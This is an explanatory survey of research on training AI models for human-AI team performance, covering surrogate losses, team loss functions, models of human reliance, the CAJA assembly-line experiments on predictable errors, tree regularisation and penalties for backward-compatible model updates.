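# Training AI for human-AI team performance: loss functions, optimisation and the cost in accuracy

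## What it means to train an AI for its team

In AI-advised decision making, a machine learning model gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges and lenders work this way with software that predicts illness, reoffending or default. Developers usually train such models to be right as often as possible on their own. A smaller group of researchers trains them for team performance, meaning the accuracy or payoff of the final decisions, after the person has used or ignored the advice. To do this, they change the training objective, or loss function, which is the number a learning algorithm adjusts the model to minimise.

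The two aims can conflict. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who must choose which patients to enrol in a costly support programme after discharge. A model predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a new model that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

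Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, an old classifier gets 50 wrong and a new one gets 20 wrong. The old classifier's errors all concern younger patients, whose files the doctor checks and judges correctly. The new classifier's errors all concern elderly patients, for whom the doctor accepts the advice without checking. The team then makes no mistakes with the old classifier and 20 with the new one. Bansal and colleagues penalised new errors during training, but the problem also arises when no model is being updated. Any model's errors do more or less harm depending on whether someone catches them, and ordinary training does not take this into account.

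### Loss, slope and surrogate

Training starts from past cases x and their right answers y. For the hospital, these would be the records of discharged patients and whether each one came back. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have tens of billions of them. The model uses its parameters to compute a probability for each possible answer from a patient's record, and recommends the most probable one.

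The usual measure of error is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If a patient returned and the model had put the chance of that at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a lecture note for graduate students, calls the same quantity cross-entropy and describes it as more or less the default for training neural networks.

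The algorithm averages this loss over the examples and then looks for a way to reduce it. It computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed a little. Each parameter then takes a small step downhill:

new value = old value − step size × slope

Finding the exact slope takes too much computation when there are millions of examples, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a few examples drawn at random, takes the step, and repeats with a new draw.

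The procedure needs a slope, which accuracy does not have. Counting 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one gives what Cho calls the zero-one loss. Suppose the model gave a patient a 0.40 chance of returning, and the patient did return. The recommendation is wrong, so the zero-one loss is 1. If a small adjustment raises the probability to 0.41, the recommendation is still wrong and the loss is still 1, so the algorithm gets no signal that the adjustment was an improvement. Log-loss, over the same adjustment, falls from 0.92 to 0.89. Without a slope, the only option is to try many settings of the parameters and keep the best, which Cho describes as notoriously difficult.

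Log-loss is therefore a surrogate loss, which the algorithm can minimise in place of the quantity people care about. Squared loss and hinge loss are also surrogates, and *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) lists both among the common approximations to the zero-one count.

Payoffs have the same defect as accuracy, in that they change in jumps and are flat in between. The hospital's payoff jumps when a recommendation flips from right to wrong. Because a doctor is involved, it also jumps when the model's stated confidence crosses the level at which the doctor stops checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, replaced this payoff with an expected one, but it still had flat stretches. In their set-up the person ignores advice the model is unsure about, so a small change to the model on those cases makes no difference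 to the team.

Using a surrogate also risks loss-metric mismatch, where the training loss falls but the measure used for evaluation does not improve. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 for each of two patients is right both times, with an average log-loss of 0.67. A second model that gives the right answer 0.99 for one patient and 0.45 for the other is right only once, but its average log-loss is 0.40, so minimising log-loss favours the second model.

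### What people do with the advice

In each round, the model makes a recommendation on a case. The person then makes a decision, sees the result and learns a little about when to follow the model's advice. Bansal and colleagues measure team performance as the total reward over many rounds, after deductions that include the person's time.

Over these rounds, the person builds a mental model, their own idea of when the AI can be trusted. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write its simplest form as a function that marks each case, as the person sees it, "trust" or "do not trust". Ideally the mental model would match the AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. (The more familiar decision boundary separates the cases where the AI recommends one action from those where it recommends another.) Where the mental model and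 the error boundary differ, the person either accepts bad advice or rejects good advice.

A perfect match may be impossible even for an attentive person. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medicine when the electronic record omits this, while the model may use test results the doctor has not seen. Patients who look alike to the doctor can then differ in the model's data, and errors that follow a strict rule in that data will seem haphazard to the doctor.

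Reliance means following the AI's recommendation instead of one's own judgement. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it only for settings where the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's. Reliance is appropriate when a person who was wrong follows correct advice, or a person who was right ignores incorrect advice.

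Many systems show a confidence figure to help with that choice, but the figure helps only if it matches how often the system is right. This match is called calibration. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the recommendations issued at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not make a model useful to a team. A model that is right 73% of the time and attaches "73%" to every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from that figure which cases to check.

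The most demanding of these terms is complementarity, which Ferrario and colleagues define as the team having a lower loss than either the person or the AI alone. If a doctor working alone errs on 20% of cases and a classifier on 15%, the team must err on fewer than 15%. When the doctor chooses between the two answers, the team still errs wherever both are wrong, so if both are wrong on the same 5% of cases, even a doctor who always chose correctly would err on 5%. Real teams seldom choose that well, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find that on average they do worse than their better member. Complementarity is also purely relative. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can meet the standard by doing slightly better together than either does alone.

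### The team loss

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, set the ordinary objective and the team objective side by side. Write m(x) for the AI's recommendation on case x, h(x) for the judgement the person would reach alone, y for the right answer, and l for a loss such as log-loss or the zero-one count. Ordinary training minimises

standard loss = average over the examples of l( m(x), y )

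Training for the team minimises

team loss = average over the examples of l( f(x, m(x), h(x)), y )

The new function f is the team's decision rule. It takes the case, the advice and the person's own judgement, and returns the final decision. In the hospital, f returns m(x) for elderly patients, because the doctor accepts the advice for them, and h(x) for everyone else.

If the person accepted every recommendation, f would always return m(x), the two losses would be the same, and standard training would be the right choice. If the person ignored every recommendation, f would always return h(x), and no change to the model could affect the result. Real cases lie in between. An example contributes to training only to the extent that the model's advice can change the decision, so training for the hospital's classifier is best focused on elderly patients.

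Making a model more accurate on some cases doesn't have to make it less accurate on others. A model that was right on every case would minimise the standard loss and give the best possible advice. The two goals conflict when the model is too simple, or the data too noisy, for it to be right everywhere. Bansal and colleagues state explicitly in their 2020 work that when a model's form limits what it can fit, gaining accuracy where people accept advice may mean losing it where they would have done the work themselves.

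### Where the decision rule comes from

Researchers can get x and y from hospital records and h(x) by asking doctors to judge cases unaided, and training adjusts m. But they have to assume f, learn it from data on how people respond to advice, or simulate it. Attempts to train AI for teams differ mainly in which of these three approaches they take.

Assuming f means writing down a plausible rule. Bansal and colleagues (2020) assume a rational person who accepts a recommendation whenever the AI's stated confidence makes accepting the better bet. In Mahmood and colleagues' rule, the person takes the advice only when their own confidence is at or below a fixed threshold. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) keeps the threshold but makes reliance below it probabilistic. The more often the AI contradicts the person on cases where they feel sure, the less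 likely they are to follow it on the others.

This last change alters what training should aim for. Suppose that on the cases where the person feels unsure, the AI errs 10% of the time and the person 40%. Under the fixed threshold, the person always takes the AI's answer on these cases, so the team also errs 10% of the time. Suppose the AI also contradicts the person on a fifth of the cases where the person feels sure. Under Amin and colleagues' formula, the chance that the person relies on the AI is then 80%, and the team's error on the unsure cases rises to 16% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%). The model could bring it back to 10% by agreeing with the person on every case they feel sure about, including those they get wrong. Under Mahmood and colleagues' rule, this would gain the team nothing. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which disagreement on confident cases lowered trust, but the exact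 one-for-one exchange between disagreement and reliance is their modelling choice, and any error in it would carry over to a model trained on it.

A learned f, usually called a behaviour model, replaces the guess with an estimate. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates from data how likely a person is to accept advice that contradicts them, given how confident they were, and builds that probability into an expected team loss. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a two-stage behaviour model from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), which predicts the probability that a person will change their answer after seeing the advice, and then how far the answer will move if it does. Such probabilities can vary smoothly with the advice, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow, unlike an all-or-nothing rule. The weakness is that the data record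 how people reacted to the advice they saw, and training then changes the advice.

Simulation becomes attractive when the person does more than accept or reject. In a conversation with a large language model, the user rephrases, objects, forgets things and changes course, which is too complex for a short formula to capture. Researchers therefore have another language model play the user, and how that model learned the role matters a good deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated user, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained against a model that was simply told to act like a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained against a model fitted to real users' messages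 won 58%. The first assistant had earned higher rewards from its simulated user during training, but this improvement did not carry over to people.

### What the objective can aim at

Objectives also differ in their measure of success. The most direct target is the team's payoff, as in the team loss above. This can be the share of correct final decisions, or the value of those decisions minus penalties for mistakes and for the person's effort. The payoff doesn't have to be converted into team performance afterwards, but the result depends entirely on f.

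Other work aims for a property that should make the model a better partner. One such property is predictable errors, since a person can learn "wrong about young patients with low blood pressure" more easily than a pattern with many conditions and exceptions. Another is errors that stay stable between versions, so that a person's mental model of one version still holds for the next. A developer can measure stability by comparing the outputs of two versions, without a formula for human behaviour. But this work still assumes that the property helps people, and only experiments with people can test that assumption.

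A language model can be trained to improve the user's outcome over a whole conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, observe that the usual training rewards each reply separately, which favours answering at once over asking what the user wants. For example, if a user writing an article asks for an introduction and then a list of conclusions, each may be good but the two may not fit together. Their objective instead scores the finished conversation by adding up how well the final result meets the user's goal, a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write, and another language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was. To score a single reply, they generate continuations of the conversation with a simulated user, each several turns long, and average their scores.

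Wu and colleagues train on conversations with a simulated user, so there is no single recommendation m(x) for a person to accept or reject, and no gradient passes back through the simulated user's words. They use reinforcement learning, which tries out replies and makes the ones that led to higher scores more probable. This works even if the score changes in jumps, but it requires generating many conversations to learn from.

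## The assembly-line experiments: which AI errors people learn to predict

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues tested whether people learn some error boundaries more easily than others. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game called CAJA. The worker decides whether each object on an assembly line is defective. The objects differ in features such as shape, size and colour. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer, and the worker can accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplies the right answer but earns nothing. After each choice, the worker sees the result and the payment.

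The game randomly picks the rule for what counts as defective, so workers can't get better at inspecting objects. They can earn money only by learning when Marvin errs. Marvin's errors follow a separate rule, such as being wrong about every small circle. Some features are easier to notice than others, so the researchers gave different workers equivalent rules built from different features, such as "red and square" or "blue and circle".

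Each condition had 25 workers. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out people who were not trying, which left about 19 per condition. This probably also removed some workers who tried but never learned to predict Marvin's errors, so the reported scores may be too high.

### What a predictable error is worth

Accepting Marvin's advice earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The penalty is large because the game is meant to resemble high-stakes decisions. If Marvin errs with probability p on some kind of object, accepting earns on average

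4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p cents

This is zero when p is 0.2. A worker should therefore accept the advice on objects where Marvin errs less than 20% of the time, and press "compute" for the rest.

Suppose two versions of Marvin are each right about 80% of objects. One is wrong about all small circles, which make up 20% of the objects, and right about everything else. A worker who knows this computes the small circles, accepts Marvin's advice on the rest and averages 3.2 cents per object. The other version errs at random, so accepting its advice earns nothing on average. A Marvin with random errors would have to be 96% accurate to earn the worker 3.2 cents per object. With these payoffs, a developer could give up as much as 16 percentage points of accuracy to get errors that follow a consistent rule, provided workers learn the rule completely.

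### Parsimony, dimensionality and stochasticity

Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary parsimonious if it has a simple description. In their experiments the description is a logical formula. Single conditions such as "small" are literals, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction. Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one conjunction ("red and square") than when they followed two ("red and square, or small and circle").

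Adding literals to a single conjunction also raised scores, although it makes the formula longer. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. If objects are either red or blue, "small red circles" covers half as many kinds of object as "small circles". Formula length is therefore a poor guide to how hard the errors are to work with, and a developer who simply penalised length could make them harder to work with.

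Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each object. Scores generally fell as workers saw more features, probably because there were more rules to consider. If each feature takes two values, there are 12 possible rules with two literals for three features and 40 for five. Extra features often make a model more accurate, and Bansal and colleagues advise developers to compare that gain with the damage to people's mental models.

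One worker learned in stages that Marvin erred on small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker began to compute small red circles but kept accepting the advice on small blue ones, and lost money again. The worker then learned to compute the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and only afterwards treated all small circles alike. Most of the worker's mistakes came before about round 45. This worker's early rule was too narrow, but other workers may form one that is too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects. Averaged over workers, the gap between actual earnings and those of a perfect player shrank as the game went on.

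The third property, stochasticity, concerns how strictly the errors follow the rule. A real model's errors are rarely clean. The model may lack a relevant feature, it may simplify difficult cases, or the outcome may be partly random. The researchers tested four combinations of error rates inside and outside the region that the formula describes. The payoff formula gives the average value of accepting in each:

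| Error rate outside the region | Error rate inside | Accepting outside | Accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

The best policy in all four is to accept outside the region and compute inside it. The share of workers who chose the better action rose over time when errors occurred only inside the region, but stayed close to 50% when errors occurred both inside and outside it.

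The payoffs may account for part of this failure. With two-sided errors, a worker who has learned the rule earns an average of only 1 cent for each object they accept outside the region. Workers would also struggle to discover that accepting these objects is profitable, because after 50 of them the observed error rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, the full gap between the actual rate of 15% and the break-even rate of 20%. The experiment does not separate the difficulty of the pattern from the weak reward for learning it, although a worker who found the region would still have avoided an average loss of 13 cents on each object inside it.

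Bansal and colleagues also report that Marvin was harder to trust when its one-sided errors were less consistent. For example, when the error rate was 70%, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in rounds when it was right. But if the objects in those rounds lay inside the error region, workers did better to distrust Marvin, because accepting its recommendations there lost them 10 cents on average.

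### Writing predictability into a loss

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers build these properties into training, and add that methods for doing so still need work. One difficulty is the error indicator e(x), which is 1 if the model's answer on case x is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is the zero-one loss again, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. A developer could replace e(x) with the probability that the model gives to wrong answers, which varies smoothly, but the penalty would then act on the model's confidence and might not change which cases it gets wrong.

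Another difficulty is that predictability depends on the whole set of errors and on who is predicting them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) deals with this by fixing a family of predictors G, for example all rules that use at most two features, and asking how well the best of them does. With squared error as the score, and g(x) as the predicted probability of an error, this gives

unpredictability = minimum over g in G of the average of ( g(x) − e(x) )²

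A two-feature rule predicts every error of the Marvin that is wrong only about small circles, so its unpredictability is 0. For the Marvin with random errors, the best prediction is a 0.2 chance of error for every object, and the unpredictability is 0.16. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the same contrast with six self-driving systems that all have an expected performance of 62.5%. The winding of the road is enough to predict one system's performance, and fog is enough for another. Predicting two more requires both features, and no simple combination of features works for the last two.

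A loss could then take the form

standard loss + λ × unpredictability

where λ sets how much the developer cares about predictability. The standard loss has to stay in the formula, because a model that is wrong about everything also has an unpredictability of 0. The minimum over G causes trouble for gradient descent as well. If G consists of logical rules, a few changed errors can make a completely different rule the best one, so the search for g adds jumps of its own.

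### Tree regularisation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, found a way round a very similar obstacle. They wanted neural networks whose predictions a person could work out by hand, and Bansal and colleagues cite their method as an example of adding a human-centred property to a loss. It uses decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction. Training proceeds as follows:

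1. Run the network on a set of reference cases and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those predictions, and prune branches that contribute little.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each case, and take the average. This average path length measures how much work a person would have to do to follow the tree.
4. Repeat this for many settings of the network's parameters, and train a second, small network to estimate the path length directly from the parameters.
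5. Train the main network to minimise its prediction loss plus λ times the estimated path length.

The second network is needed because fitting a tree gives no gradient. The second network's estimate varies smoothly with the main network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce it. Old examples become less relevant as the main network changes, so the researchers retrain the second network on recent parameter settings, supplemented with random ones. In their speech recognition task, they did this once every 25 passes through the data. An ordinary pass took 2,116 seconds, and one that included retraining took 3,977. The average over all passes was 2,191 seconds, less than 4% longer than an ordinary pass.

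Wu and colleagues tried the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not. When the trees used between 2 and 10 questions on average, their networks scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks simplified with standard penalties on parameter size. This gain is relative to other simple models. It doesn't show that a network can be simplified without losing accuracy, since the best score still depends on how long a tree the developer will accept.

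The tree also only approximates the network. The two agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, with the lowest agreement on deaths in hospital. A sepsis specialist said the trees helped in judging whether to trust the model, and noticed that one tree gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death. This is useful evidence about auditing a model, but it comes from experts reading trees, not from measurements of people's decisions.

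The method may not scale well either. The estimator takes every parameter of the main network as input, and even the moderately sized networks in these experiments had thousands. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), which fits separate trees to different regions of the data, reports that even one such estimator can be hard to optimise. A language model with tens of billions of parameters would need a different kind of estimator.

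Tree regularisation simplifies a model's predictions, but this can make its errors more complicated and so harder to learn. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes the true decision boundary from the model's, and errors occur where the two disagree. Suppose a hospital's model predicts readmission for everyone over 70 and for nobody else. Its predictions are easy to work out, but if readmission depends on a dozen features, so do its errors, and a doctor would have to know who will actually return to predict them. By contrast, a model that is wrong only about young patients with low blood pressure makes errors that are easy to describe, even though its predictions are nearly as complicated as the true pattern of readmission.

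One could fit the tree to the model's errors instead of its predictions, but the loss would then have to penalise the errors that the tree misses as well as path length. If a model errs at random on 20% of cases, the best tree has no splits and predicts "right" every time, so its path length is zero even though it misses every error. Bansal and colleagues anticipate this problem, warning that making an error boundary more parsimonious might make it more stochastic.

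### The nearest existing losses

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no loss that directly penalises errors people cannot predict, though one may exist. The closest methods either address a different aspect of errors or use a statistical predictor in place of a person.

*Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) uses a weighted loss to make an image classifier's mistakes match what people expect. The loss penalises confusing two similar categories less than confusing two unrelated ones. This affects which wrong answer the classifier gives. A person still wouldn't know which images it will get wrong, and they need to know that to decide whether to accept its advice.

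Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to do well and to be easy to assess. An evaluator watches the agent in a few test scenarios, much like an examiner in a driving test, and predicts how well it will do elsewhere. Training maximises

J − βL

where J is the agent's average return (its total reward), L is the squared error of the evaluator's predictions, and β is the weight on predictability. They prove that with a fixed evaluator, increasing β can never increase the return. The proof is short. Let A be the best agent for a weight β and B the best for a larger weight β′. Then

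J(A) − βL(A) ≥ J(B) − βL(B)

J(B) − β′L(B) ≥ J(A) − β′L(A)

Adding the two lines gives (β′ − β)(L(A) − L(B)) ≥ 0, so B is at least as predictable as A. The first line then implies that J(A) ≥ J(B). The same argument applies to a classifier trained with the unpredictability penalty above. If training finds the best model for each penalty weight, increasing the weight cannot lower the standard loss. The proof doesn't show how large the drop in performance is. Deshmukh and colleagues reduce it by training the evaluator alongside the agent, and report smaller prediction errors with competitive returns in six simulated games and movement tasks.

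*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) focuses on the worst failures. A developer scores how close a system comes to failing on each case in a small test set, then extends a straight line through the highest scores to forecast the worst case in a much larger deployment. The training loss is the squared error of that forecast. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three.

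Training on the forecast loss raised the agent's average return by 27%, compared with 18% for ordinary training for higher return. It also improved the agent's worst result on new layouts by more. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14 with the forecast loss and 15 with ordinary training. The forecast loss reduced the error more only after the researchers added a statistical correction to the forecasts, when the error fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

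In another experiment, they told a language model to keep a password secret and trained it to make its leaks easier to forecast. In a run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore discards any gradient that would raise a risk score. A loss based on people's predictions would need similar protection, since people can also predict the failures of a model that always fails.

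To replace the straight line with people's actual expectations, developers would need a model of those expectations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected some of the necessary data. Their 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, record how people judged a language model's chances on one question after seeing it succeed or fail on another. They found that language-processing software could predict these judgements. Such a predictor could replace g in the unpredictability formula, but Vafa and colleagues used theirs to evaluate models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

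### Later studies of how people model AI errors

CAJA workers had no reason to expect any particular pattern of errors from an unfamiliar adviser, but in other settings people bring assumptions with them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on four topics and estimated how well another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. Participants who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points higher than themselves on each set of 12 questions, but rated other people only 0.8 points higher, although the researchers had matched the AI systems' actual scores to those of the people. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics. Someone who assumes that a system is about equally good at everything has little reason to look for an error boundary.

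Such assumptions can survive experience. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) asked people with 50 to 100 hours of practice at the strategy game StarCraft II to play with an optional AI helper. The players had strong incentives to learn when the helper was useful, but many started with badly mistaken ideas about it. The researchers found no evidence that the players' mental models or scores improved significantly until they were given explanations of the helper's actions. Workers in CAJA learned from payoffs alone, but the AI's errors there depended on two or three visible features, while a StarCraft battle changes from moment to moment.

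Teaching people a model's error patterns is an alternative to changing the model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) first looked for patterns worth teaching. For each group of questions, they calculated coverage (the group's share of all the model's errors) and error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones). They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, where the model is wrong at least one time in three. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that as a model improves, a smaller share of its remaining errors may fall into patterns simple enough to teach.

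The researchers then taught 20 people where GPT-3.5-turbo tends to fail on multiple-choice questions, and 18 of them got better at predicting its failures. However, the study had no untaught group for comparison, participants saw the same questions before and after the teaching, and all of them were doctoral students or their friends. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied what they had been taught to questions it didn't fit.

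Stringham and colleagues measured how well people predict the AI's errors because Mozannar and colleagues had taught people the same patterns in 2023 and found no improvement in team accuracy. One explanation is that a person can know the AI is probably wrong and still not know the right answer. This problem doesn't show up in CAJA, because its compute button always supplies the answer. Predictable errors help a doctor only when the doctor or someone else can judge the case better than the model.

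It might also matter whether errors occur where people expect them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen failures on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

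The researchers suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice, and that people may tolerate strange errors as long as they can predict them. This would fit the CAJA results, but the experiment varied only the number of errors and where they occurred. Anthis and colleagues call for studies that also vary how easily people can learn the pattern. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in July by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, which was the central comparison in *Beyond Accuracy* seven years earlier.

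### How far the game resembles real work

Workers in CAJA can't judge the objects at all, so every acceptance reflects trust in Marvin. This gives a clean measure of trust. When people can do a task themselves, someone who gives the same answer as the AI may be trusting it or may have reached that answer alone, a problem that *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) raises in its own experiments. However, the game leaves out human expertise, which is usually the reason for having a person in the team.

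Marvin's errors are also artificially regular, because the researchers wrote the rules for them using features that every worker could see. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* also used a simulated AI and acknowledges that the AI's error boundary was easier to understand than usual. With a real model, the researchers would have struggled to identify the correct lessons themselves.

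Workers in the game also learn the result of each decision immediately, and they see Marvin fail often. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns, and a model that is 99% accurate makes only about one error per hundred cases for the doctor to learn from. Finally, Marvin's error boundary stays fixed for the whole game, whereas developers regularly replace deployed models. Bansal and colleagues did change Marvin partway through a separate CAJA experiment.

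## The update penalty: keeping new versions from making new errors

When a developer replaces a model, its users keep their mental model of the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed adding a term to the training loss that penalises the new version for errors the old one did not make. They took the idea from backward compatibility in software engineering, which means that programs that depend on a component still work after it is updated.

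### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

An update is locally compatible with a user if the new model is right on every case where the user trusts the AI and the old model was right. For the doctor in the readmission example, this rules out new errors on elderly patients but allows them on younger ones. An update is globally compatible if the new model is right on every case the old one got right, which makes it locally compatible with any user. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues use the global version.

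Few updates meet this standard in full, so they measure how close an update comes:

compatibility score = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new model is right on 85, but these include only 68 of the 80 that the old model got right. The score is 68/80, or 0.85. The new model has corrected 17 of the old model's 20 errors and introduced 12 new ones.

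A score of 0.85 is no higher than chance would produce here. If the new model's errors were unrelated to the old model's, the new model would be right on about 85% of any group of cases, including those 80. The score therefore means little unless it is compared with the new model's accuracy.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, added a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the example this is 3 out of 15, or 20%. They added it because a very accurate new model can have a high compatibility score even if nearly all its errors are new to its users.

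### Three versions of the penalty

Ordinary log-loss for a yes-or-no question is

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the probability the new model gives to yes. (Bansal and colleagues omit the minus sign in their workshop paper, and minimising that version would reward wrong answers.) This loss ignores the old model, so they add a term called dissonance:

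new loss = L + λ × dissonance

A larger λ puts more weight on compatibility. They tried three versions of dissonance:

| Version | Where the old model was right | Where the old model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New-error | Log-loss against the right answer | No penalty |
| Imitation | Log-loss against the old model's probability | Log-loss against the old model's probability |
| Strict imitation | Log-loss against the old model's probability | No penalty |

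With new-error dissonance, training gives a weight of 1 + λ to cases the old model got right and a weight of 1 to all others. The old model doesn't change during training, so these weights are fixed and gradient descent can still minimise the loss.

The penalty can reduce accuracy when the model can't fit every case. Suppose 30 patients look identical in the hospital's data, so a model must give them all the same prediction, and 20 of them returned. The old model predicted that none would, so it was right about 10. Ordinary training makes the new model predict that all 30 will return, which is right for 20 but creates 10 new errors. With the penalty, the 10 patients who did not return have a total weight of 10(1 + λ). When λ is above 1, this exceeds the total weight of 20 for those who did. The new model then repeats the old prediction, which avoids the 10 new errors but leaves the 20 old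 ones.

Imitation dissonance comes from distillation, a technique for training one model to reproduce another's probabilities. It copies mistakes along with everything else. Suppose a patient returned and the old model had put the chance of that at 0.2. The log-loss pulls the new model's probability towards 1, and the imitation term pulls it towards 0.2. The combined loss is lowest at

p = (1 + 0.2λ) / (1 + λ)

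which falls below 0.5 when λ is above about 1.7, so the new model makes the old mistake again. Strict imitation avoids this by applying only where the old model was right, but it still copies the old model's confidence. If the old model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, the penalty is smallest when the new model also gives 0.6, even if the new data justify 0.95.

### The user study

To test whether compatibility matters to people, Bansal and colleagues had workers play 150 rounds of the CAJA game. At round 75, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% in one of three ways. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For the second, which received a compatible update, the boundary shrank, for example from all blue squares to only small blue squares. For the third, Marvin began making errors on objects it had previously got right.

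Scores improved after the compatible update. They were lower after the incompatible update than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because workers had to learn the new boundary.

The game's payoffs make this result likely. For a worker who knows the boundary perfectly, the update raises average earnings from 3.2 to 3.4 cents per object, which adds up to 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. The worker loses 16 cents by accepting one wrong recommendation, so a single mistake while relearning cancels the benefit. With ten times as many rounds after the update, the benefit would cover nine mistakes. Whether mistakes made while relearning outweigh a gain in accuracy depends on how long people will use the new version and how serious each mistake is.

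### How compatible ordinary retraining is

The researchers also measured compatibility on real data, with classifiers that predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay and whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using log-loss alone, and averaged the results over 500 runs:

| Classifier | Data | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
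|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

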